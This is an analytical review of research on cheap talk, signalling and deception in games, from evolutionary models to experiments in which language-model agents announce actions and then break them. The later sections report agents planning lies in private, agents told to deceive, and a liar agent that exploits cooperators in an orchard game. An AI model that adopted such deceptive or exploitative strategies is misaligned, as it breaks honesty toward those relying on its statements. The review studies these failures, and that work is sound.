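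Heller and Mohlin found that in almost all games, only outcomes with the highest total payoff can be stable. Their argument uses Robson's handshake, with preferences in place of messages. In a population stuck with a worse outcome, mutants that recognise each other can do better and spread. If players can punish a partner who deviates from the best outcome, whether that outcome is stable depends on a comparison of two numbers.

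In Heller and Mohlin's model, cooperation is stable when the gain from defecting against a cooperator is smaller than the effective cost of deception. The effective cost is the cost of a higher level of sophistication divided by the chance that an agent at that level deceives the least sophisticated opponent, using whichever level gives the lowest result. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the gain from defecting is 2. If the only higher level costs 0.5 and agents at that level deceive an opponent a fifth of the time, the effective cost is 2.5 and cooperation is stable. If they succeed half the time, the effective cost falls to 1 and cooperation is no longer stable. In the Stag Hunt, an agent gains nothing by deserting a partner who hunts stag, so cooperation is stable however low the effective cost is.

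Two assumptions make this result more favorable to cooperators than it may be in practice. The first is that agents that are good at deceiving are equally good at detecting deception. The second is that whenever deception fails, the honest agent automatically learns its partner's true preferences, though merely doubting a stranger's message would not reveal them.

Szolnoki and Perc (2014) dropped the second assumption in *Costly hide and seek pays*. Their agents live on a grid and come in three types. Conditional cooperators cooperate unless they recognise their partner as a defector. Open defectors don't hide, and cooperators recognise them with some probability. Mimics give up some of their payoff for a disguise that always fools cooperators. Two agents who cooperate get 1 each, and two who defect get 0 each. When only one defects, the defector gets 1.3 and the cooperator gets −0.3.

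If cooperators always recognise open defectors and the cost of the disguise is low, the three types replace each other in a cycle across the grid: cooperators displace open defectors, open defectors displace mimics because they avoid the cost of the disguise, and mimics displace cooperators. As this cost rose, mimics first declined but then, oddly, became more common. The increase probably occurred because a higher cost slows the mimics' spread among cooperators, and the additional cooperators displace open defectors, the mimics' main rivals. Further rises in cost reduced the number of mimics only after the open defectors had died out. Above a cost of about 0.4, only cooperators remained.

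When the disguise lowered a mimic's payoff by 0.2, better detection of open defectors also hardly changed the share of cooperators, because mimics replaced the open defectors. A test that catches only careless exploiters can therefore let careful ones take their place. This result assumes that no cooperator ever sees through a disguise. That assumption is extreme, but an imperfect disguise could have a similar effect if it escaped the test often enough.

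Cooperators might also try to hide their signal from potential mimics. Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath (2018), in *Evolution of Cooperation via Covert Signaling*, modelled signals that the intended audience understands and other people miss, such as a joke that depends on shared knowledge. However, their model assumes that the population has already suppressed free riders, so it cannot show whether covert signals keep mimics out. In the model, the signals instead help people find similar partners without offending dissimilar people whose help they may need later.

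When people must accept whichever partner is at hand, covert signalling beats open signalling if the odds of meeting a dissimilar partner exceed the extra benefit of being liked multiplied by the share of covert signals that similar people miss. If three people in four are dissimilar, the odds are 3. If the extra benefit is 2 and similar people miss half the signals, the product is 1, so covert signalling does better. Secrecy might delay a mimic, which first has to notice the signal and work out what it means, but an exploiter that already belongs to the audience can send the signal as well as anyone else.

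### Agents that learn their own signals

Agents can also learn through reinforcement, by repeating whatever has earned them rewards. Most of the well-known experiments on signals learned this way are now mainly of historical interest, because their agents started without language and had to discover what a symbol could mean as well as whether to believe it.

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained agents to agree on how to divide goods. The agents could send proposals, whose meaning the game fixed in advance, and symbols with no fixed meaning. Agents rewarded only for their own share learned to negotiate fairly through proposals but could not use the symbols effectively. Agents rewarded for the total of both shares learned to use the symbols and found the best strategy.

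Cao and colleagues took this to suggest that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review of the field, connects the result with Crawford and Sobel's analysis of conflicting interests. But the self-interested agents may have been silent because they had no reason to believe each other, or because they had something useful to say but failed to find a common code.

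In *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), Michael Noukhovitch and colleagues varied how far the interests of a sender and a receiver diverged. They found that self-interested agents could learn to communicate when their interests conflicted partly, but not when they conflicted strongly. The more their interests overlapped, the more they communicated. In the negotiation game that Cao and colleagues had used, communication emerged only if both agents stood to gain from it.

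In their experiment, Jaques and colleagues rewarded speakers for influencing listeners. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* reports that ordinary cheap talk, without that reward, did not help self-interested agents in the same kind of game. The experiment therefore suggests that speakers with an added reason to seek influence may learn to offer something useful. It does not suggest that agents left to their own interests will do so, which the argument about ignoring a bad channel requires.

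Self-interested agents may also learn to withhold information. In a 2009 experiment, Sara Mitri, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller evolved control programs for robots that looked for food and could emit blue light. The first generations emitted light at random, but because successful robots gathered around the food, the light was brightest there and led others to it. The robots competed for places at the food, so later generations emitted less light near it. This made the light less useful to all the robots, without any of them having to send a false signal. They never stopped giving away information entirely, because the less informative the light became, the less a robot gained by hiding its own.

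Cao and colleagues also had one agent negotiate with a community whose members cared about others' rewards to different degrees. They found that negotiation could go better when the agent was able to identify its partner. A learner that can tell its partners apart can respond differently to the same symbol depending on who sends it, whereas the agents in the handshake models see only the signal.

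Mimicry can help agents that share a goal start to communicate. Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, suggested that such agents could escape from babbling by copying a signal that is already useful. In their simulation, two agents had to stand on the same square as a resource to collect it. The resources sometimes emitted signals, which gave the agents a reason to approach the source. An agent that had found a resource could then send the same signal to attract its partner.

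Cope and McBurney compared agents that could copy all of the resources' signals, one of them, or none. They trained ten pairs in each condition with reinforcement learning on a 10 by 10 grid.

| Signals the agents could copy | Average reward after training | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 8.51 | 0.91 |
| One of five | 11.90 | 1.26 |
| None | 9.84 | 7.92 |

Agents that could copy every signal improved earliest but ended with the lowest average performance. They had no symbols of their own, so a listener could not tell whether a signal came from a resource or from its partner. Agents that could copy one signal used it much more often when their performance began to rise, and less often after it levelled off. The differences in the final averages are less certain than they look, because results without copying varied too widely for ten runs to give a precise average. It is clearer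 that copying made success more consistent.

Cope and McBurney gave both agents the same reward, so neither could gain by misleading the other. If one agent had instead profited from drawing its partner away from a resource, it could have used the copied signal to do so, because the partner would have responded in the same way.

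## What happens when language-model agents can talk before they act

Agents built on language models don't have to discover what a symbol means, because they learned human language in training. They may still disbelieve each other or fail to do what they announced.

Experiments on people provide a benchmark. David Sally's *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995) pooled experiments from 1958 to 1992 and found that letting people talk raised cooperation by roughly 40 percentage points. Daniel Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) combined 45 results and found an average effect of 1.01 standard deviations, which means that a typical person who can communicate cooperates more than about 84% of people who cannot. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages, for which the equivalent percentage is about 68%.

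AI agents exchange text, so the figure for written messages is the fairer comparison. That figure is an average over many games, though, and the students who exchanged written notes in Charness's single Prisoner's Dilemma hardly ever cooperated.

### One word before the hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) reported a much larger effect in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*. Four different language models played three rounds of the stag hunt from *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, in which a successful joint hunt gives each agent 10 and hunting hare always gives 3. The cooperation rate was 0% without messages and 96.7% when each agent could first broadcast one word. The agents quickly settled on the word "stag", which made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds.

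Without messages, groups made up of two pairs, each from one model family, did better than groups of less closely related models. Related models may find it easier to guess what the others will do. Messages raised the paired groups' cooperation rate from 52.2% to 100%, and their average payoff over three rounds from 17.9 to the maximum of 30.

The direction of the effect fits the theory, since an agent in a stag hunt should cooperate if it is confident enough that its partners will. The size of the effect is less certain. Madmoun and Lahlou call this a pilot study and don't report how many games they ran. Their prompt for games with messages also told each agent that its goal was to send a word that would help it coordinate with the others, while the prompt for silent games set no such goal. Some of the increase may come from that instruction rather than from the words the agents sent.

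Madmoun and Lahlou also tested a public goods game with punishment. In each round, four agents each received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so an agent got back only 0.4 of each token it contributed. An agent could then spend one token to make another lose three. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the tokens, but the average payoff fell from 184.4 to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

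That would be important evidence that talk can hurt cooperators, but the payoffs need checking. In another version, the experimenters multiplied the pot by 4, and agents with messages contributed everything, so each should have earned 80 tokens a round, or 800 over the ten rounds described. The reported average is 480, which matches six rounds. If the games with messages lasted only six rounds, the payoff per round in the first version rose from 18.4 to 21.3, and talk did not lower payoffs on average.

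The paper tested stronger models in the version with the multiplier of 4. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview contributed nothing when they could not send messages and everything when they could. But with four players and a multiplier of 4, a contributor gets back every token it gives, so these models lost nothing by contributing. The test therefore does not show that talk would help them when cooperation requires a sacrifice or a risk.

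### Talk and steadier play

Lorè and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on smaller models. They used Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. 19,200 pairs of agents played ten rounds without knowing when the game would end. In half of the pairs, each agent sent one sentence before every round without first seeing its partner's.

The researchers mainly measured switching, meaning how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Messages reduced the switching rate from 63.8% to 18.9%. Without messages, agents switched more often than they would have by tossing a coin, because many of them strictly alternated between cooperating and defecting. Among Qwen agents that couldn't send messages, 91.5% switched at every opportunity.

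In this experiment, the agents mostly settled on cooperation, and payoffs rose. Less switching need not mean more cooperation, since an agent that always defects never switches either.

| Game | Both cooperate, silent | Both cooperate, with messages | Payoff per round, silent | Payoff per round, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 42.2% | 72.3% | 2.34 | 2.74 |
| Snowdrift | 48.3% | 75.3% | 2.25 | 2.81 |
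| Stag Hunt | 55.9% | 82.5% | 3.38 | 4.37 |
| Harmony | 57.5% | 83.4% | 3.40 | 4.43 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the share of rounds in which one agent cooperated and the other defected also fell, from 33% to 20%. Such gains are possible in theory when the game is repeated, and neither agent had instructions to deceive the other.

The results for Harmony suggest that trust is only part of the explanation. In that game, cooperating earns a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so a sensible agent needs no reassurance, yet messages raised payoffs about as much as in the Stag Hunt. They seem to have helped largely by stopping the agents from alternating. The differences between models fit this explanation. In the Stag Hunt, messages raised the payoff per round by 1.96 for Qwen and 1.81 for Granite, which alternated heavily without messages, but by only 0.15 for Gemma and 0.02 for Falcon,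 which already hunted stag about nine times in ten.

In the replays that tested filler text, the partner's real message lowered Qwen's expected rate of switching by 12.9 percentage points, while filler such as "The sky is blue" lowered it by 7.4. Filler lowered Falcon's rate slightly more than the real message did. The latest message made no clear difference to Granite's rate, although messages reduced its switching by 73.5 points over whole games. Their effect on Granite probably built up through earlier messages and the play that followed them.

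Lorè and colleagues varied the partner's last action and had the partner either promise to seek mutual benefit or declare that it would put its own score first. Gemma's choices were steadier when the message matched the action, that is, when a partner that had cooperated promised mutual benefit or one that had defected declared self-interest. The other models showed a similar interaction on average, so even small models interpret a message in the light of recent behaviour.

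When agents could talk before acting, play became significantly steadier in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and less steady in five. In all five, the prompt presented the game as a social or team interaction.

Talk may also help agents recover from a lapse. Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe a game without messages in which one agent defected in the sixth round to test its partner. The two then retaliated out of step and ended up defecting permanently. In a game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17, but one had announced its defection and said it hoped to cooperate afterwards. They cooperated again in round 18. Each example is a single game, chosen to illustrate how the agents reason.

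### Announcements written by the experimenters

Higher cooperation does not show how reliable each message is. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether models would do what they had announced. Nine models played six single-round games in groups of three to five. The experimenters told each model what it and the other players had announced, then asked what it would do. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios.

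The experimenters assigned these announcements so that every model would face the same situations. They argue that a model that breaks an assigned commitment would probably break its own too, but this doesn't follow, because a model that writes its own announcement can avoid promising something it doesn't intend to do.

Overall, the models contradicted their announcements 56.6% of the time. A model that ignored its announcement and always picked the action with the highest payoff would do so more often. Three of the games have two actions, and the experimenters assigned each as the announcement equally often, so this model would contradict its announcement half the time. In the other three games, which have six actions, it would do so five times in six, or 83%. Its average would be 67%, which is exactly the average GPT-5-mini had. Because the overall rate is lower, announcements seem to have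 had some influence, even though the models did not write them. Qwen3-30B contradicted its announcement only 29.4% of the time.

Many of these departures would have hurt nobody. In the game Weakest Link, each player's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, with a deduction for the player's own effort. If one player has announced an effort of 2, another who announced 5 gains by dropping to 2, and the others lose nothing. Models broke their announcements 72.9% of the time when they could gain by doing so without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when a profitable break would harm the group. These figures assume that everyone else does what they announced.

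Shi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.1, rate how aware of the break each explanation seemed for 20,428 broken announcements. For most of the nine models, the majority of explanations showed little or no awareness. The researchers conclude that these models were usually pursuing payoffs without reflection, not deliberately deceiving. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, and a model that never promised to follow its announcement has little reason to mention breaking it.

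### Announcements written by the agents

In a second study, *When Agents Lie*, published in July, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents write their own announcements. Groups of five played ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan. The agents then made their announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, and chose their actions in private. After the round, they saw what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Each agent's ratings became part of its prompt for the next plan.

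The study used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in 126 combinations of game, group and speaking order, with 20 runs of each. These models are much more capable than those tested by Madmoun and Lahlou or by Lorè and colleagues, though OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones. The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran the same model.

| Game | What each agent chooses | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
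|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | A cheap or expensive dish, with the bill split equally | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar | Go to a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than half go, or stay home | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | How many fish to take from a lake that can collapse | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Whether to accept a lower payoff to prevent a disaster for those who don't volunteer | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
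| Public goods | How much to put into a shared pool | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link | How much effort to make | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude agents kept every announcement in Weakest Link, where they all made the maximum effort and earned the best possible payoff, but they broke most of their announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma. The rates count any difference between announcement and action as a break, so an agent that announces a catch of three fish and takes two has broken its announcement, even though it leaves more fish in the lake.

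Agents had usually planned these breaks. Across the 18 combinations in the table, about 79% of broken announcements came from agents whose private plan already differed from what they announced. The prompt asked each agent separately what it planned to do and what it would say, which may have encouraged it to make the two differ. The plans are also self-reports and may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

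GPT agents in the Volunteer's Dilemma were the clearest exception. Nearly all of their broken promises were unplanned, so they may have been responding to the other agents' announcements. An agent in that game earns 0 if it volunteers and 1 if it leaves the job to someone else, but if nobody volunteers, every agent loses 5. Because the group needs only one volunteer, hearing another agent promise to volunteer is a reason not to. In the first round, 98% of Llama agents and 60% of Claude agents announced that they would volunteer, but none of them did, and all of them lost 5.

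#### Learning to be honest

Some groups became mostly honest after seeing the results of a single round. In the Diner's Dilemma, every Claude agent broke its announcement in the first round, but only 6% did in the second, and the rate then stayed between 12% and 28%. The agents still didn't cooperate. They kept ordering the expensive dish and mostly stopped promising to order the cheap one. Ordering the expensive dish raises a diner's own payoff by 3.8, after its share of the extra cost, and lowers the payoff of each of the other four by 1.2. Each diner gets 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish but only 2 if everyone orders the expensive one, and the Claude agents kept earning 2.

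GPT agents in the same game kept promising cheap and ordering expensive for all ten rounds. They also earned 2, so lying gave them no advantage over the Claude agents. Since every GPT agent lied in the same way and none acted on the others' promises, the announcements carried almost no information, much as in a babbling equilibrium.

In the public goods game, Claude and GPT agents both became more honest, but Claude agents ended up contributing more. Each agent has five tokens and earns 5 if everyone keeps them all, or 7.5 if everyone contributes them all. The share of announcements that Claude agents broke fell from 100% to 8%, and their average payoff rose from 5 to 6.07, so they were contributing about two tokens each by the end. For GPT agents, the share fell from 97% to 5%, but their average payoff ended at 5.03, so they had mostly learned to announce truthfully that they would contribute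 almost nothing. Truthful announcements help agents coordinate only if some of them are willing to cooperate.

### Announcing the selfish action and playing the cooperative one

Llama and GPT agents broke their announcements at almost the same rate in the Diner's Dilemma, but GPT agents announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one, while Llama agents did the reverse. Ordering the cheap meal gave Llama agents an average payoff of 2.99, close to the maximum for a cooperating group. Llama agents were the most cooperative group and GPT agents were among the least cooperative, so the rate of broken announcements alone was a poor measure of cooperation.

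Announcing selfishness had no clear benefit for the Llama agents. It gave the others no reason to cooperate, and it did not win their trust either. Llama agents rated each other 1.07 out of 5 on average, although nearly all of them cooperated in nearly every round. The ratings apparently reflected whether agents did what they had announced, not whether they had helped.

The same habit was wasteful in the El Farol game. Llama agents announced that they would go to the bar, but almost all of them then stayed home and earned nothing. Two of the five could have gone and earned 10 each without making anyone worse off.

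These cases show why the payoff test needs actions and payoffs as well as messages. The Llama agents sent dishonest signals in both games but did not use them to exploit anyone.

### Mixed groups

The July study also put different models in the same group. The table shows average payoffs per round in the Diner's Dilemma when one agent ran a different model from the other four.

| Group | Lone agent, announcing first | The other four | Lone agent, announcing last | The other four |
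|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Llama, four GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 | 0.23 | 2.68 |
| One Llama, four Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 | −0.10 | 2.67 |
| One GPT, four Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 | 6.31 | 1.82 |
| One Claude, four Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 | 5.54 | 1.98 |
| One Claude, four GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Llama did worse than its partners in all of these groups. A Llama agent would have earned at least 2 by ordering expensive every time. Llama's losses began in the first round and continued through all ten, so experience didn't correct them. Announcing last, after hearing all the others, didn't help a lone Llama agent either.

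Shi and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the models treat announcements. In their account, Llama treats announcements as binding, so it orders the cheap option when the others promise to. GPT and Claude treat them as non-binding and order the expensive option whatever anyone has promised. If this is right, an ordinary model can exploit another company's model without any instruction to deceive, because the second model acts on promises that the first does not keep.

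The payoffs fit this account, but when Llama agents played among themselves, they heard four announcements of expensive orders and ordered cheap anyway, so they did not seem to treat announcements as binding. A simpler explanation is that Llama tends to order cheap whatever it hears. In the April study, an older Llama model ordered cheap in 21 of 24 scenarios, in which the other diners' announcements varied.

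When one Llama agent announced first in a group with four Claude agents, the Claude agents' orders matched Llama's announcement 80% of the time, while Llama's orders matched the Claude agents' announcements only 55% of the time. This difference doesn't show that Claude is the model that treats announcements as binding, because an agent that always orders expensive matches every announcement of expensive, whether or not it takes the announcement into account.

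Llama ordered cheap less often with other models, however. The payoffs imply how often each side ordered cheap or expensive, because in any round a diner who orders expensive earns 5 more than one who orders cheap. When a lone Llama agent announced first, it ordered cheap in about 31% of rounds with GPT agents and 52% with Claude agents, compared with nearly all rounds with other Llama agents. The GPT and Claude agents ordered expensive practically every time. Llama was responding to something, possibly the others' announcements, their past orders or its own low payoffs.

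The results also depended on how many Llama agents there were. Two Llama agents grouped with three Claude agents still lost, averaging 0.64 against 3.34, but two grouped with three GPT agents averaged 4.38 against 1.53. Those payoffs imply that the GPT agents ordered cheap about nine times in ten, which is hard to reconcile with how they played elsewhere. A fixed difference in how the two models read announcements would not predict this reversal.

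Every group in the July study could make announcements, so the study cannot show how much of Llama's loss came from that ability. An agent that often orders the cheap option will lose to agents that order the expensive one even if nobody says anything. Measuring how announcements affect the payoff gap would require running the same mixed groups without them.

Some differences in payoff involve no exploitation. In the El Farol game, a lone Claude agent playing with four Llama agents averaged 7.40 when it announced first and 8.55 when it announced last, while the Llama agents averaged 0.04. The Llama agents earned almost nothing because they stayed home, as they did when they played among themselves. Claude went to the empty bar, although Llama agents in this game usually announced that they were going, and its gain did not lower their payoffs. In the Diner's Dilemma, by contrast, adding a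 Claude agent reduced the Llama agents' average payoff from 2.99 to less than 2.

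## When one agent in the group lies: who gains from the channel

Shi and colleagues ran their mixed groups only with messages. But Tirapongprasert and colleagues put deceptive agents among honest ones and had them play the same games with the message channel open and closed.

All the agents ran on Gemma 3, a small model with 12 billion parameters, and only one part of their instructions differed. Neutral agents received no character description. Benevolent agents were told to care about a partner's payoff as much as their own and not to deceive, but to defend their score if a partner tried to exploit them. Deceptive agents were told to put their own payoff first and were allowed to mislead others if it served their interest. Each game lasted 30 rounds, though the agents did not know this. Every action had a 10% chance of being flipped to its opposite, so a partner could not be sure whether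 a defection was deliberate.

### Pairs that meet repeatedly

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent chose its action and then wrote one sentence, which its partner read before the next round. A message could therefore explain the last action as well as announce the next one.

Honest agents used messages to restore cooperation and to signal their next action. After both players had defected, neutral agents went back to cooperating 22% of the time with messages and 9% of the time without. Messages from neutral and benevolent agents carried about half a bit of information about the sender's next action, compared with 0.02 bits for deceptive agents. A message that always revealed which of two equally likely actions would follow would carry one bit. Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, while neutral agents broke 1.1% and benevolent agents broke none.

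These lies earned the deceivers little. An agent that always means to cooperate still defects by accident in one round in ten, so its partner has reason to forgive a single defection. Three accidents in a row would happen only once in a thousand times, so a deceiver's repeated defections soon stop looking accidental and its partner can stop cooperating. The table shows what each type earned per round. The paper does not state whether the channel was open, but the figures match its results with messages.

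| | Against a neutral agent | Against a deceptive agent | Against a benevolent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral agent earns | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive agent earns | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent agent earns | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

A deceptive agent earns 1.69 against a neutral partner's 1.55, a gap of 0.14, but earns 0.05 less than a benevolent partner. In this game, a player gets 5 points ahead whenever it defects and its partner cooperates. The 0.14 gap means that the rounds in which the deceiver did this to the neutral partner outnumbered the rounds in which the partner did it to the deceiver by only about 3% of all rounds.

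A rare deceiver in a neutral population would earn 1.69 per round while the neutral agents earned 2.33 from each other, so deception would not spread. Tirapongprasert and colleagues put the payoffs into the replicator equations and repeated the calculation 2,000 times with resampled games. Without messages, an all-neutral population was stable in 86% of the samples and an all-deceptive one in 26%. Both can be stable in the same sample because the outcome can depend on the starting mix. With messages, deceivers died out, and the population usually became entirely benevolent.

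Benevolent agents spread partly because they earned 2.34 from neutral partners, who earned only 1.84 in return, so their spread is not a clear win for cooperation. An entirely benevolent population also earns less per round (1.90) than an entirely neutral one (2.33). Even with messages, benevolent agents intended to cooperate only 33% of the time, perhaps because their instruction to defend their score made them quick to retaliate. Their spread is also a projection from 15 games per pairing, since no agents actually reproduced or changed type.

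The researchers also looked for signs of planned betrayal in the deceptive agents' text. They found none in the private reasoning and only weak ones in the messages. The model's internal activity perfectly separated planned betrayals from sincere promises. But they recorded this activity as the model stated its chosen action, so they may have detected the decision to defect rather than an intention to deceive. A partner in the game could not have seen this activity anyway.

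### The liar in the orchard

The results were very different in the orchard game, where four agents choose each round between harvesting apples and cleaning up waste. The table shows average payoffs per round when three agents of one type shared the orchard with one of another type.

| Group | Single agent, silent | Each of the others, silent | Difference | Single agent, with messages | Each of the others, with messages | Difference |
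|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deceptive, three benevolent | 3.76 | 2.14 | 1.62 | 7.13 | 1.38 | 5.75 |
| One deceptive, three neutral | 3.92 | 2.03 | 1.89 | 7.87 | 1.21 | 6.66 |
| One neutral, three benevolent | 4.03 | 1.72 | 2.31 | 1.50 | 2.39 | −0.89 |

With one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones, the channel favoured the exploiter. Opening it widened the payoff gap from 1.62 to 5.75 and cut the cooperators' own payoff from 2.14 to 1.38. The wider gap is 5.75 in the paper's table but 5.43 in its text, and either figure is more than three times the gap without the channel.

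The group's total payoff nevertheless rose by 1.09, from 10.18 to 11.27. The liar gained 3.37, while the three benevolent agents lost a combined 2.28. A researcher who measured only the total payoff would have concluded that communication helped.

The liar gained by getting the others to do more of the cleaning. Deceptive agents had pledged to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. The honest agents cleaned 62–63% of the time without messages and 71–78% of the time with them. The orchard needs an average of two cleaners per round to stop waste from building up. Three honest agents supply about 1.9 without messages and between 2.1 and 2.3 with them, so with messages the orchard can stay productive without the liar's help.

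The last row of the table helps separate the effect of lying from that of selfishness. Without messages, a neutral agent took advantage of three benevolent ones at least as much as a deceptive agent did, earning 4.03 while the benevolent agents earned 1.72. But neutral agents almost never lied about what they were doing, and with messages the neutral agent's payoff fell to 1.50 while the others' rose to 2.39. Messages therefore protected the benevolent agents from a free rider that told the truth but exposed them to one that lied. The extra text in the prompt is also unlikely to explain the liar's gain, since both groups received messages.

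Opening the channel also hurt a lone benevolent agent grouped with three deceptive ones. Its payoff fell from 1.86 to 0.79, while each deceptive agent's payoff rose from 2.64 to 3.32.

Honest groups did not gain much from talking either. In the group with one neutral and three benevolent agents, the total payoff fell from 9.19 to 8.67, and in the group with one benevolent and three neutral agents, it fell from 9.38 to 8.38. Tirapongprasert and colleagues explain that these agents coordinated to clean too much and left apples unpicked. The harvesters split the whole crop however few they are, so apples go unpicked only when all four agents clean. A liar that keeps harvesting prevents this, which may be another reason groups with a liar produced more.

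The study's main weakness is that its agents were assigned characters. The neutral and benevolent agents were unusually honest compared with the larger models in the previous section, which often did not do what they announced even when nobody had told them to deceive. A liar might find fewer trusting partners in a group of those larger models. Gemma 3 is also much weaker than current models, which might notice the deception sooner or lie more skilfully. The experiment is good evidence that a channel can multiply a liar's advantage, but the size of the effect may differ for other agents.

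### Withholding cooperation from one agent

Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two games to whether cooperators can deny the benefits of cooperation to a particular agent. Economists call benefits that can be denied in this way excludable. The benefits of cooperation are excludable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the benefits of a clean orchard are not.

The researchers also suggest that the public channel made it harder to hold a liar to account, since no single partner was responsible for calling it out. But each agent's prompt listed, by name, what every other agent had done in recent rounds. The honest agents could see who kept harvesting but mostly had no way to act on it.

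The two games differ in other ways, including the number of players, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of excludability. A better test would keep the orchard and add a way to exclude an agent from it. Several studies have done something similar in other games.

Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014), in *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, simulated groups whose members could contribute to a shared good. Cooperation did not last when anyone could join a group, even though agents could stay out of groups they distrusted. It did last when a candidate needed every existing member's approval. *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network* reports similar results from experiments with people, in which Maier-Rigaud and colleagues found that letting people expel group members could raise both contributions and net earnings,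 whereas fines did not raise earnings.

If people can warn a cheat's next group, they may not need to expel the cheat from the current one. Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016), in *Gossip Versus Punishment*, let some participants in a public goods game send notes about group members to those members' future partners. This option raised cooperation and individual earnings. The option to pay to fine another member had no overall effect on cooperation and lowered earnings. A note costs the sender much less than a fine, and it lets future partners withhold cooperation from the person it describes.

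Language-model agents can use warnings in this way too. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents took turns giving and receiving help, with a new partner each time, so nobody could repay or punish a past partner directly. After each meeting, the recipient could tell the whole community how the donor had behaved. Suppose that helping takes 1 point from the donor and gives the recipient 3, and that agents refuse to help anyone with a record of refusing. A donor that refuses keeps 1 point now but misses out on 3 in the next round, when its turn to receive comes. It should help if it values a point in the next round at least a third as much as a point now. Across eight models, this gossip generally increased cooperation, and the community gradually shut out persistent defectors. The community also coped with some false gossip, because agents could compare what they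 heard with their own experience.

Agents that have the power to exclude a member may not use it. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents write and vote on laws for a shared fishery. Laws that removed a named member made up 16.9% of proposals, but only 1.6% of those laws passed. When Rehm put one such law to a vote repeatedly, it won approval 8% of the time if the preview named the member who would be removed immediately, and 55% of the time if the removal came later. These agents were considering exile because fish were scarce, so they might be more willing to remove a member for lying.

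A group that cannot exclude anyone does not always suffer from a member with a record of lying, either. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public goods game in which five agents each received 20 tokens a round. The experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6 and split the result equally among the five. Qwen Plus agents contributed nothing when they played among themselves without messages, and when they could send messages they often promised more than they gave. But when one Qwen agent played with four Claude agents, with messages and no punishment, the group contributed an average of 19.5 tokens each over 20 rounds. Even if the Qwen agent caused the whole shortfall, it kept back an average of only 2.5 tokens a round and so earned 2.5 more than each Claude agent, whereas an agent that contributed nothing would have earned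 20 more.

The Qwen agent had no instruction to deceive and seems to have followed the others' example. But in groups that contained both Qwen and Grok, another model that contributed little on its own, both models' contributions fell towards zero by the last round. Seyedin and colleagues ran each of these groups only twice, both times with messages, so the results cannot show whether the messages kept the single Qwen agent cooperating.

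The size of the shared benefit also matters. When Shi and colleagues had agents split a restaurant bill, a lone Llama agent that announced first earned 2.60 less per round than its Claude partners. In their public goods game, the gap between mismatched models was at most 0.45. Players cannot exclude anyone in either game, so excludability alone does not determine how much a liar gains.

### A false "stag"

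Cooperators also cannot exclude a liar from the four-player stag hunt introduced earlier, because the hunt fails unless all four take part. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou replaced one of the four language-model agents with a simple program that always announced "stag" and then hunted hare. The other three agents ran on different models and played five rounds with the program.

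Without the program, all four agents hunted stag together in 77% of rounds. With the program, its own choice made every hunt fail, so the other agents' choices are more informative than the success rate. They chose stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second, and 38% in the last.

The paper reports that half of these agents' choices remained cooperative despite the betrayal. That average includes the first round, before the agents had seen any betrayal. Over the remaining four rounds, about 38% of their choices were stag, and none of those choices earned anything.

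Some models learned much faster than others. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good after the first betrayal, and models of this kind averaged 2.42 per round. Qwen and Llama usually kept trying to cooperate and averaged 0.45. After losing four rounds in a row, one Qwen agent took the latest cooperative messages as a possible sign of "a growing trust among the players". Not all newer models persisted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched for good in all 17 of its four-player games with the program, but in only 8 of 14 six-player games.

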